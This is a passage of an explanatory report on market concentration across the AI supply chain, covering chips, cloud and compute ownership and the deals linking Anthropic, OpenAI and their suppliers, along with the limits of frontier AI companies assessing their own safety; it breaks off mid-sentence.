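# Concentration in the AI supply chain and the problem of AI companies assessing their own safety

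## The AI supply chain and who checks it

Artificial intelligence (AI) reaches the public through a chain of suppliers. Some companies make chips, some run the data centres that house them, some train the models, and others build those models into the chatbots and office programs that people use. A few very large companies do several of these jobs. The most capable models carry risks that worry governments, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and outsiders learn about these risks mostly from the companies that built the models.

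### Five layers

In 2025, Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the central bank-owned Bank for International Settlements (BIS), divided the AI supply chain into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models and applications.

Hardware here means specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU does thousands of calculations at once, which is mostly what training or running an AI model requires. Cloud infrastructure is the data centres full of these chips and the business of renting them out. Familiar providers include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Training data is the text, images, audio and video from which a model learns, some of it public and some owned by a single company. A foundation model is the large model that this training produces, which people can adapt to many tasks. Applications, such as ChatGPT or the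 programming assistant GitHub Copilot, are what the user sees.

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) uses slightly different names for the same five layers and identifies which of the twenty largest AI firms work in each. It counts a firm as present in a layer if the firm sells something there or builds it for its own use. Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent Alphabet are present in most or all of the layers. Chip manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC are more specialised. OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the strongest models, sell little in hardware or cloud services and build capacity in both through deals with partners.

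### From a question down to the chip

Most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms and news organisations rather than through the firms that build it, as Miriam Vogel of the non-profit EqualAI points out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). For example, a customer might ask her bank's app why a shop abroad refused her card.

The bank wrote the app, but it probably did not train the model behind it. The app adds the bank's instructions to the question and sends both to a model that belongs to, say, OpenAI. The bank may pay OpenAI directly or go through a cloud company. The research group Epoch AI notes that the big clouds offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers.

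A model is a very large file of numbers that needs chips to run. OpenAI and Anthropic still relied mainly on rented chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026). OpenAI, which owns few of the chips it uses, rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a newer cloud company focused on AI. Anthropic rents mostly from Amazon and Google.

The cloud company bought the chips, most likely from Nvidia. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* describes the rest of the supply chain. Nvidia designs and sells chips but has no factories, so TSMC manufactures them. A company such as SK Hynix of South Korea supplies the very fast memory that the processor needs beside it. To print such small circuits, TSMC needs lithography machines, which it buys from ASML in the Netherlands.

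The answer returns to the customer's phone by the same route. OpenAI used the training data earlier, when it made the model, and doesn't use it during this exchange. The bank has no easy way to find out what the data contained.

That leaves the bank poorly placed to judge what it has bought. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit of a company like the bank would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. The same dependence helps the public when a developer fixes a fault, because every application that uses the model can benefit. For both reasons, it makes sense to start checking with the developer, although a bank still has to examine how the model behaves in its own business.

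### Compute and the frontier

Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Chips differ a great deal in speed, so Epoch AI counts compute in equivalents of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Epoch divides the highest number of simple operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because it is based on the chips' specifications, and the useful work a chip does also depends on the task.

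A hyperscaler is a company that owns data centres on the largest scale. The term usually covers Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and sometimes Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these five own most of the world's AI compute. Depending on the company, some of that compute goes to cloud customers, some to the company's own AI laboratory and some to products such as search and advertising.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Brundage and colleagues include any model whose performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. Under that definition, a model can lose its frontier status without changing, as the best models improve. Others define frontier models by the compute used in training, commonly with a threshold of 10^26 operations. This has the practical advantage that a developer can calculate the figure before anyone has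 tested the model. Brundage and colleagues prefer capability because it is more directly connected to risk.

A frontier developer is a company that trains such models from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do. Epoch AI lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as the developers with the most compute. It would in principle add the leading Chinese labs, which have less compute but compete on capability. The bank in the example is not a frontier developer because it only deploys a model.

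### Who does the checking

People who write standards for ordinary products have long classified checks by who carries them out. The first party is the maker, the second party is the customer, and a third party is independent of both. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, also distinguishes a supplier's declaration, in which a maker states that its own product meets a standard, from a certification, in which a body independent of maker and user states this. The Energy Star label on efficient appliances, for instance, relies on independent certifiers.

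Carnahan and Phelps say that a supplier's declaration is generally suitable where a failure would do little harm, where makers of bad products face suitable penalties, or where someone can take those products off the market. Frontier models fit these conditions badly, because the possible harms include catastrophic ones and a company that has published a model's weights (the file of numbers that defines the model) cannot recall the copies.

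Still, self-assessment is useful, and few people propose to abolish it. The developer's staff can examine the model during training, test it without its safeguards and read the internal records. *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, recommends combining internal and independent evaluation. Internal assessments help companies find risks and build expertise, and they give outside evaluators something to verify. The riskiest systems may also need independent evaluation.

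A customer knows things the developer does not, especially how the customer will use the model. But the customer can usually only ask the model questions and read the answers, which specialists call black-box access. Many third parties have the same limited access. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting problem, which is that the company has access but lacks the credibility that an outsider without such access may have. Most proposals for outside checks are attempts to give one party both access and credibility.

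The term "second party" can mislead, because some writers on AI policy use it for a vendor that the developer hires rather than for a customer. A group of advocacy organisations did so in a passage that the NTIA quotes. Whether a hired tester counts as independent depends on the terms of the contract.

### Evaluation, compliance audit and adequacy assessment

Checks also differ in what they are meant to establish. The differences are easiest to see using the example of a frontier AI framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it will find, judge and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. Many companies call it a safety framework. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Lawmakers increasingly rely on these frameworks and on companies' reports about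 them.

A framework might require only that, before each release, the company test whether the model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon and add safeguards if the score passes a certain level.

An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. In this case it produces the score, and it stops there.

In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the company followed its own framework. This includes whether staff ran the required test before release, ran it on the model they released, and added safeguards when the score called for them. The auditor can't learn this from the model's answers, and so needs documents and interviews with employees. Homewood and colleagues prefer "review" for voluntary checks of this sort, because "audit" tends to mean a more formal process, often one required by law.

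An adequacy assessment is an outside judgement of whether following the framework would keep the risk acceptable. The assessor asks whether the level is too high, whether the test could miss the danger and whether the safeguards would stop a determined person. These questions are harder, and competent people will disagree about the answers.

A company can comply with its own safety commitments even when those commitments are inadequate. Brundage and colleagues give the extreme case of a developer that claims only to have thought about safety before deploying a system. An auditor could confirm that claim, but that would not make anyone safer. Less extreme cases already exist. Homewood and colleagues note that some companies define acceptable risk relative to what their competitors have deployed. Such a company could follow its framework exactly while risk rose across the industry.

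Outsiders can do part of an adequacy assessment from published text alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Reading a framework can reveal that a promise is vague, but cannot establish whether anyone kept it.

### Marking their own homework

In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, complained that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He said they had incentives to build the best models quickest, and the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". The complaint has since become common. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares the situation with accounting, where a public company does not decide whether its own financial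 statements deserve a clean audit.

Sunak's statement that only AI developers test the safety of their models is out of date. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested some models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then addressed. But Brundage and colleagues point out that when outside testers use non-public information, the developer can still substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

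The homework comparison is also too mild. A pupil who marks her own homework has at least answered questions that a teacher set. A frontier developer gains from the release of its model, and in a pure self-assessment it controls four steps:

1. Design. The company chooses which dangers to test for, how to measure them and what result would count as too dangerous.
2. Running the test. The company picks the version of the model, the tools it may use and the effort that goes into drawing out its abilities. The version matters a good deal. A model with its safeguards on may refuse a dangerous request, and the test then measures refusal instead of ability.
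3. Interpretation. The company decides what the result means: whether the score is a real warning or an artefact of the test, and whether good behaviour in the laboratory will carry over to ordinary use.
4. Reporting. The company decides what regulators and the public hear. It can soften a bad finding or leave it out, within whatever the rules allow.

Even an honest team under a deadline could go wrong at any of the four steps. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a release can go ahead on time. They also mention groupthink and the fact that developers cannot foresee every way people will use their systems.

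Mistakes at an early step are hard to spot later. If the company never tested for a danger, careful testing and candid reporting of other risks will not reveal it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes two kinds of outside assessment. In a confirmatory assessment, an outsider examines how the developer conducted its tests and whether the conclusions hold up. In a robustness assessment, outsiders typically use their own methods. An outsider who only repeats the developer's test can catch a botched run or a generous interpretation, but also repeats any flaws in the test's design. An outsider who uses a different test may find dangers the developer did not look for.

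Publishing everything would not solve the problem either. Some details must stay confidential, such as those that would help someone build a weapon or get around a safeguard, and much of the rest means little to readers without expert knowledge.

The objection to AI companies assessing their own safety applies however many developers there are. Fifty small companies could all assess themselves, and a regulator could in principle inspect a monopolist fully. A link between market concentration and weak checking therefore needs evidence. How far do concentration and self-assessment make each other worse? Which institutions could supply evidence about a model's safety that is independent of the company that built it?

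## How concentrated each layer is

Some layers of the AI supply chain have one supplier and others have a dozen. ASML is the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, while at least five well-funded developers are trying to build the best model. The available figures vary in reliability, because some come from companies' reported revenue and others from analysts' estimates of undisclosed purchases.

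### Machines, factories and memory

Lithography is the most concentrated part of the supply chain. Printing the smallest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet light, and ASML is the only company that sells machines that use it. According to the OECD, Nikon and Canon, the other two large lithography firms, have not managed to make such machines work. Chip-design software is a little less concentrated, with Cadence, Synopsys and Arm together holding over 60% of the market.

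ASML's largest customers are foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies. TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei, put TSMC's share of foundry revenue at a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC's share was 64.4% in 2024 and 69.9% in 2025, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). The next largest foundries, Samsung and China's SMIC, had 5.9% and 5.4% in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

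These percentages cover chips of every kind, including those in phones and laptops, so they understate TSMC's position in AI. In 2024 the company's leadership said that 99% of the world's AI accelerators (chips specialised for AI) used TSMC technology. This is the company's own figure, though the OECD repeats it and describes few alternatives. Samsung is competing for custom AI chip orders, and Intel has reportedly begun making its most advanced chips in volume in the United States.

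In 2025, SK Hynix had more than half of the market for high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI processors need. Samsung and Micron were the other main suppliers. New generations now arrive quickly, so market shares may have changed since.

### Nvidia's share depends on who counts as a rival

The OECD cites an estimate that Nvidia has over 80% of the market for GPUs used in AI. That figure excludes Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips, which are not GPUs but do much of the same work.

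Nvidia has a smaller share of AI computing power than of GPUs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total for all the leading AI chips at roughly 20 million, so Nvidia supplied about two thirds. Google's TPUs made up nearly a fifth.

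Two thirds is the fairer measure of where the world's AI compute came from, but 80% was closer to the truth for a company that wanted to buy chips to install in its own building, because the big technology companies typically offered their in-house chips only through their own clouds.

That has started to change. Google now sells TPU systems to other data-centre operators, and these sales contributed noticeably to its cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is about a tenth of the computing power the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025. Broadcom has also begun shipping OpenAI's first chip, and its chief executive said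 that the newest TPU at least matches Nvidia's Vera Rubin, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. He was talking to investors about his own product, so the volume of orders is better evidence that Nvidia has a serious competitor.

China is becoming a separate market. Nvidia still led there in 2025, with 54% of AI accelerators to Huawei's 28%, according to the OECD. Huawei has since become the larger source of computing power, after tighter US export controls interrupted Nvidia's official sales.

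More competition in chip design does little for the layer below it, as long as TSMC makes nearly all the competing chips.

### Who owns the computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google had about 25% of the world's total, or about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of these were TPUs, while the other four companies relied mostly on Nvidia chips.

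Everyone else owned much less. Meta had about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and CoreWeave, the largest of the newer AI clouds (often called neoclouds), had about 850,000. All Chinese companies together held just over 5%.

No public register records who owns AI chips, so Epoch AI has to work it out. It first estimates how many chips each maker sold, mainly from reported revenue and average prices. In-house chips are then easy to assign, since TPUs go to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company has many customers and does not publish what each one bought.

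Nvidia tells investors that the largest cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Estimates by analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia imply that in 2024 Microsoft provided about 21% of that revenue, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each. Epoch's researchers compare such shares with each company's capital spending. They raised Meta's share for 2025 to about 13%, because at 11% Nvidia equipment would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's budget during a huge AI expansion, which they found implausible.

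They also correct for bulk discounts. If the hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than other customers, each dollar buys them (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price. With half the market and a discount of 5 to 10%, they get about 3 to 6% more chips. The researchers run the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and publish the middle result.

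The estimate's main weakness is that most of the analysts' figures date from 2024 or the very beginning of 2025. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so most of the chips are assigned to owners based on shares from a smaller market. An error of a few percentage points would still leave five companies with a clear majority, but it could significantly change the eight-point rise since early 2024.

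The data also leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, although Epoch AI notes that these are few compared with Google's and Amazon's. A chip generally counts once its maker books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches it on. Some data centres assigned to one company are partly owned by outside investors.

Smuggling matters more for China's share. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents may have reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls. Chinese companies' 5% share excludes these chips, and adding the highest estimate would raise it to roughly an eighth of the world total. The hyperscalers' 71% would not fall, because the researchers assume that the smuggled chips came out of other customers' purchases.

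Older reports sometimes give a lower figure for the hyperscalers. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), published on 10 April, puts their share at more than 60%. Five days later, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips a second time under unnamed owners and inflated the world total by about 5%.

The ownership estimates stop at the end of 2025, and the ranking of owners could have changed since then, given how many TPUs Broadcom has shipped. Epoch's newer work, from September 2026, covers who uses compute rather than who owns it.

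### Cloud services, and how to put a number on concentration

The simplest measure is the concentration ratio, the combined share of the largest few firms. According to Synergy Research Group figures reported by TelecomTV, Amazon had 26% of cloud infrastructure revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft had 19% and Google had 16%, for a three-firm ratio of 61%.

The trouble with the ratio is that it ignores how the leaders divide their share. Three firms with about 20% each get the same score as one firm with 59% and two with 1%, and customers would find those two markets very different. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) deals with this by squaring each firm's percentage share before adding:

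HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large firms much more weight. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Here is the sum for the cloud market, with the middle of the ranking from ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre, AWS perd du terrain*:

| Provider | Share of revenue (%) | Contribution to HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26 | 676 |
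| Microsoft | 19 | 361 |
| Google | 16 | 256 |
| Alibaba and Oracle | 4 each | 32 |
| SpaceX | 3 | 9 |
| CoreWeave and Anthropic | 2 each | 8 |
| Twelve others | 1 each | 12 |
| Total | 88 | 1,354 |

The missing 12% belongs to firms too small to appear in the ranking. If each has half a percent or less, together they add at most 6 points.

Under the 2023 merger guidelines, the US Justice Department calls a market moderately concentrated if it scores between 1,000 and 1,800 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, and highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The European Commission's 2004 guidelines set thresholds at 1,000 and 2,000. Cloud services fall between the lower and upper thresholds in both sets of guidelines.

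Authorities use these thresholds mainly to judge mergers, so they also look at how much a deal would raise the index. A merger raises it by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If Microsoft and Google combined their clouds, the HHI would rise by 2 × 19 × 16, or 608 points, to about 1,960. Under the 2023 guidelines, US officials would presume this merger harmful because it would raise the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800.

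The index can also show changes that the ratio doesn't. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, Amazon lost three points of market share, Microsoft lost one and Google gained three. The three-firm ratio fell only from 62% to 61%, but the three firms' contribution to the HHI fell from 1,410 to 1,293 because market share had shifted from the largest firm to the third-largest.

A result like this depends on how the market is defined. Omdia put Amazon at 32%, Microsoft at 22% and Google at 12% for the last quarter of 2025, according to TechRadar's *Cloud spending soars as hyperscalers up AI investment*. Those three shares alone give 1,652 points, not far below the US threshold for high concentration. Omdia and Synergy also both measure cloud services in general, and only about a third of Synergy's market consists of services specific to AI. Neoclouds had 5% of the whole market in early 2026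 and a substantially larger share of its AI segments, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that's accelerating* (2026).

By the same arithmetic, TSMC's 72.5% share contributes over 5,250 points by itself, which puts chip fabrication far above any threshold. The HHI for compute ownership is closer to that of the cloud market. Google's quarter contributes 625 points, and the other four hyperscalers, which hold 46% between them, would add 529 if their shares were equal. The total is at least about 1,150, and somewhat more in practice because their shares are unequal. So five companies can own 71% of the world's AI compute without the HHI reaching the level that US authorities call high.

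The HHI is calculated separately for each market, so it does not capture one company's presence in several markets at once. Google, for example, ranks at or near the top in chip design, compute ownership, cloud services and frontier models.

### Owning compute and using it

OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear among the owners of AI chips, yet they are among the largest users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers:

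| Developer | Middle estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

OpenAI's range overlaps almost entirely with DeepMind's, so either could have been first. OpenAI's figure has the better evidence behind it, because the company disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converted into a number of chips. As a check, Epoch AI also estimated the number from OpenAI's reported cloud bill and got 1.64 million. The main evidence for Anthropic is a memo in which OpenAI gave its investors its estimate of Anthropic's capacity, and Epoch AI allows for a larger error in that figure.

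OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used roughly 20 to 30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to a tentative estimate Epoch AI published in May. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about how long new chips wait before they are installed. About 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were in operation if the delay is three months, but only about 12 million if it is six. With the laboratories inside Google and Meta included, the total is probably still under half.

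Much of the rest is used for cloud services and recommendation systems. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Outside estimates suggest Meta used roughly half of its own for recommendation systems in mid-2025. These systems choose the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram and Facebook. Smaller developers use some of the remaining compute, as do companies that run freely available models or build AI for biology, robotics and video.

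This makes use look less concentrated than ownership, but the gap may not last. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total compute tripled in 2025. In an Epoch AI illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of world compute and keep growing at OpenAI's recent rate. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. This extrapolates from very few years of data, and the supply of chips might not allow it. Still, spending in 2026 has moved in that direction. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

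### Competition and the cost of entry

Nobody has a monopoly on frontier models. There are no agreed market share figures for this layer, partly because Google and Meta use their models inside products that they do not sell separately. The compute figures suggest that the top few developers have broadly similar resources. Their commercial positions can also change quickly. For example, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026.

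Open-weight models add another kind of competition. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run the model without paying the developer for each use. Chinese companies make some of the strongest. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. The index covers only cyber capabilities, and the gap could be different for other skills. Still, a gap like this means that a frontier developer has only a limited time to charge for an ability before something similar is available for free.

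Revenue has not shifted as much. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. This may be because customers will pay a lot for the newest model. Revenue also understates how much people use open-weight models, because a company that downloads one and runs it on its own chips may pay the developer nothing.

GPU rental prices are weaker evidence against monopoly than they used to be. The price of renting one H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, according to Epoch AI. In 2026 GPU rental prices rose by about 30%, and Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely cause. Prices can rise in a competitive market when supply is short, so the increase does not prove that anyone is abusing a dominant position, but it does put more financial pressure on small developers that have to rent.

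Building costs far more than renting. Epoch AI puts 2025 capital spending at about $110 billion for Microsoft, about $90 billion for Google and $72 billion for Meta, including some spending unrelated to AI. It expects the industry's AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. The hyperscalers can pay for much of this with profits from older businesses, which newcomers lack, though the spending now takes up most of those profits. Even OpenAI, which mostly rents, planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

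A company that can raise enough money can still enter the cloud market. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, launched cloud services in 2026 and had about 3% of the market by the third quarter. Its customers include Anthropic, which agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for capacity that xAI had built for itself. Smaller neoclouds are also growing fast. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told TelecomTV that many of the newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that he expects consolidation.

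## How chip makers, clouds and model developers are tied together

Newcomers to the AI supply chain struggle largely because they have to spend so much before their first sale. The same costs lead chip makers, clouds and model developers to enter one another's businesses and sign contracts that can run for a decade.

### Why large firms have an advantage

The costs of designing a chip and training a model are fixed, meaning they stay the same however many customers a company serves. Designing a chip takes thousands of engineers, years of research and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the OECD, and the most advanced factories earn an acceptable return only at very large scale.

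Anthropic's accounts show that it spent about $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At least $5.9 billion of this went on training, research and internal use, and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware).

Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on training and research in half a year, roughly as Anthropic did, and that serving each user costs another $40, a figure chosen only for illustration. The average cost per user is

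F / n + c

where F is the fixed cost, n is the number of users and c is the cost of serving one of them. With 10 million users, this comes to $600 + $40, or $640. With 100 million users, it comes to $60 + $40, or $100. If both developers charge $150, the large one makes $50 on each user and the small one loses $490.

A small developer can train a cheaper model, and many do, but then it has to sell something weaker than the leaders' newest product. The leaders also keep spending more. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year. Much of the extra revenue from the growing AI market goes into a more expensive next model, which raises the cost of keeping up, whereas in most industries a growing market makes room for more firms.

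Serving customers may also get cheaper with scale. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the cost of serving customers little more than doubled. But Tom's Hardware cautions that a compute shortage helped hold that cost down, because Anthropic could not meet all demand.

A company can also save by working in several layers. Nvidia's gross margin is over 70%, so a chip it sells for $100 costs it less than $30 to supply, before research and other overheads. A cloud company that designs its own chips can keep some of that margin. But it has to pay its own engineers and a partner such as Broadcom, so designing chips only makes sense if it needs a huge number of them. Being large in one layer therefore makes it easier to afford entry into the next. Frost and colleagues find that the largest US AI companies worked in two of the five layers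 on average in the early 2000s and now work in three or four. These companies also account for nearly 70% of recent deals by AI firms in the market for models.

Network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, help some leaders stay ahead. Nvidia benefits from one through CUDA, the software programmers use to run AI on its chips. Most AI programmers know CUDA, so they write software for it, which gives new buyers a reason to choose Nvidia. Gambacorta and Shreeti describe another feedback loop, in which a cloud company uses its compute and its customers' data to build better models, which attract more users and generate more data. That loop is probably weaker because, as they also note, additional data may bring diminishing returns in some uses.

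Chips are scarce. Anthropic, which buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, says that TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand. A supplier with more orders than chips can favour customers that order early and in bulk. Companies that build data centres also want a guaranteed tenant before they borrow billions for construction. A young model developer can't easily give that guarantee on its own, but an investor that owns data centres can both supply it with chips and help finance it.

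### How Amazon's partnership with Anthropic works

In October 2026 Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company must file before it sells shares to the public. Companies are legally liable for serious misstatements in this filing, so it is better evidence about these deals than the press releases that announced them.

Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic by the time of the filing and promised up to $15 billion more, according to Bloomberg figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Amazon releases the remaining money in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Amazon's investment therefore grows as Anthropic gives its cloud more business.

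In return, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon Web Services (AWS) through April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments, according to Mint's *Explained*. It can end the contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

Amazon records Anthropic's payments as cloud revenue and, as an investor, also gains when Anthropic's value rises. Fortune (2026) reported from a company filing in April that the first $8 billion or so Amazon invested in Anthropic had grown to about $74 billion on paper.

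Amazon then sells access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through a service called Bedrock. It bills the customers, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. The clouds kept about 16 cents of every dollar of such sales in 2025, as calculated in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). They may keep more now. Anthropic's fees to sales partners, which include the clouds, rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, when its sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft were about $7.8 billion. Those sales made up 48% of its revenue, up from 11% in 2023.

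Amazon is Anthropic's investor, supplier and sales agent, and it is also a competitor because it trains its own models. Anthropic warns in the filing that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. It also says that moving its work to other providers would be costly and slow.

Amazon's leverage over Anthropic comes from contracts and from Anthropic's need for chips, neither of which would appear in a register of shareholders. Amazon does not control Anthropic in the usual sense. It has no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Their agreements limit Amazon's stake to 12%, although Amazon can waive the limit. Once Anthropic is public, its founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

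### Anthropic's other suppliers

Google has a similar arrangement with Anthropic, with a larger minimum. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the minimum rose from $114.5 billion in the October filing to $121.3 billion in the November amendment. Microsoft is also a supplier, shareholder and reseller. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and offers it credit to help pay the rent. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* puts that potential financing at $42 billion.

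| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Supplier's financing of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | About $23 billion invested, up to $20 billion more |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | About $18 billion invested, up to $15 billion more |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Up to $5 billion, announced in 2025 |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Up to $42 billion in credit |

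Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI are easier to cancel. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can end them on 90 days' notice. This protects Anthropic if demand falls, but it also lets SpaceXAI, a rival developer, take the chips back. The contracts have grown since the first deal and could now cost Anthropic up to $120.5 billion into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity.

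Chip makers make similar deals. Nvidia said in 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which runs some of its models on Nvidia's chips. AMD, Nvidia's most direct rival in GPUs, has a large supply agreement with OpenAI that lets OpenAI acquire up to 160 million AMD shares as it deploys the chips. AMD is giving its customer a stake in itself, the reverse of Amazon's deal, but both companies still gain from a larger order. ASML, far upstream in the supply chain, has also invested in the French model developer Mistral.

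### Does the money go round in a circle?

Critics call these arrangements circular. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, for example, and the developer spends it all on that company's cloud, the cloud company reports $10 billion in revenue although no outside customer has paid for anything. The investment appears as an asset rather than an expense, so profits look better too. Shareholders may then mistake spending funded by the company for outside demand.

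By the end of June 2026, most of the money investors had put into Anthropic had not gone back to them. The company had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures from the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Its revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year was well above its $9 billion compute bill, though some of that revenue came from the cloud companies, which use Claude in their own work and products.

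Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in future contractual obligations in November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, and estimated another $150 to $175 billion under deals without fixed amounts. The $895.4 billion alone equals about thirteen years of revenue at the company's third-quarter 2026 rate. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

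If Anthropic's revenue fell short, it might have to use its suppliers' financing to pay those same suppliers, and the critics' description would then be accurate. Amazon could lose cloud revenue and much of the value of its stake. It might also have to find new tenants for the data centres it built for Anthropic, including the Rainier campus, which exists to train and run Anthropic's models.

### Microsoft and OpenAI after exclusivity

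The oldest of the big partnerships, between Microsoft and OpenAI, has become looser. Microsoft first invested in 2019 and became OpenAI's only cloud provider. As recently as 2025, Gambacorta and Shreeti could use the deal as an example of how clouds lock in developers.

The companies have since rewritten the terms twice. Under the agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, OpenAI could offer some products on other clouds, but products that it developed with third parties and sold through its programming interface still had to run on Azure. OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. An amendment in April 2026 removed the remaining exclusivity. Microsoft (2026) gives the current terms:

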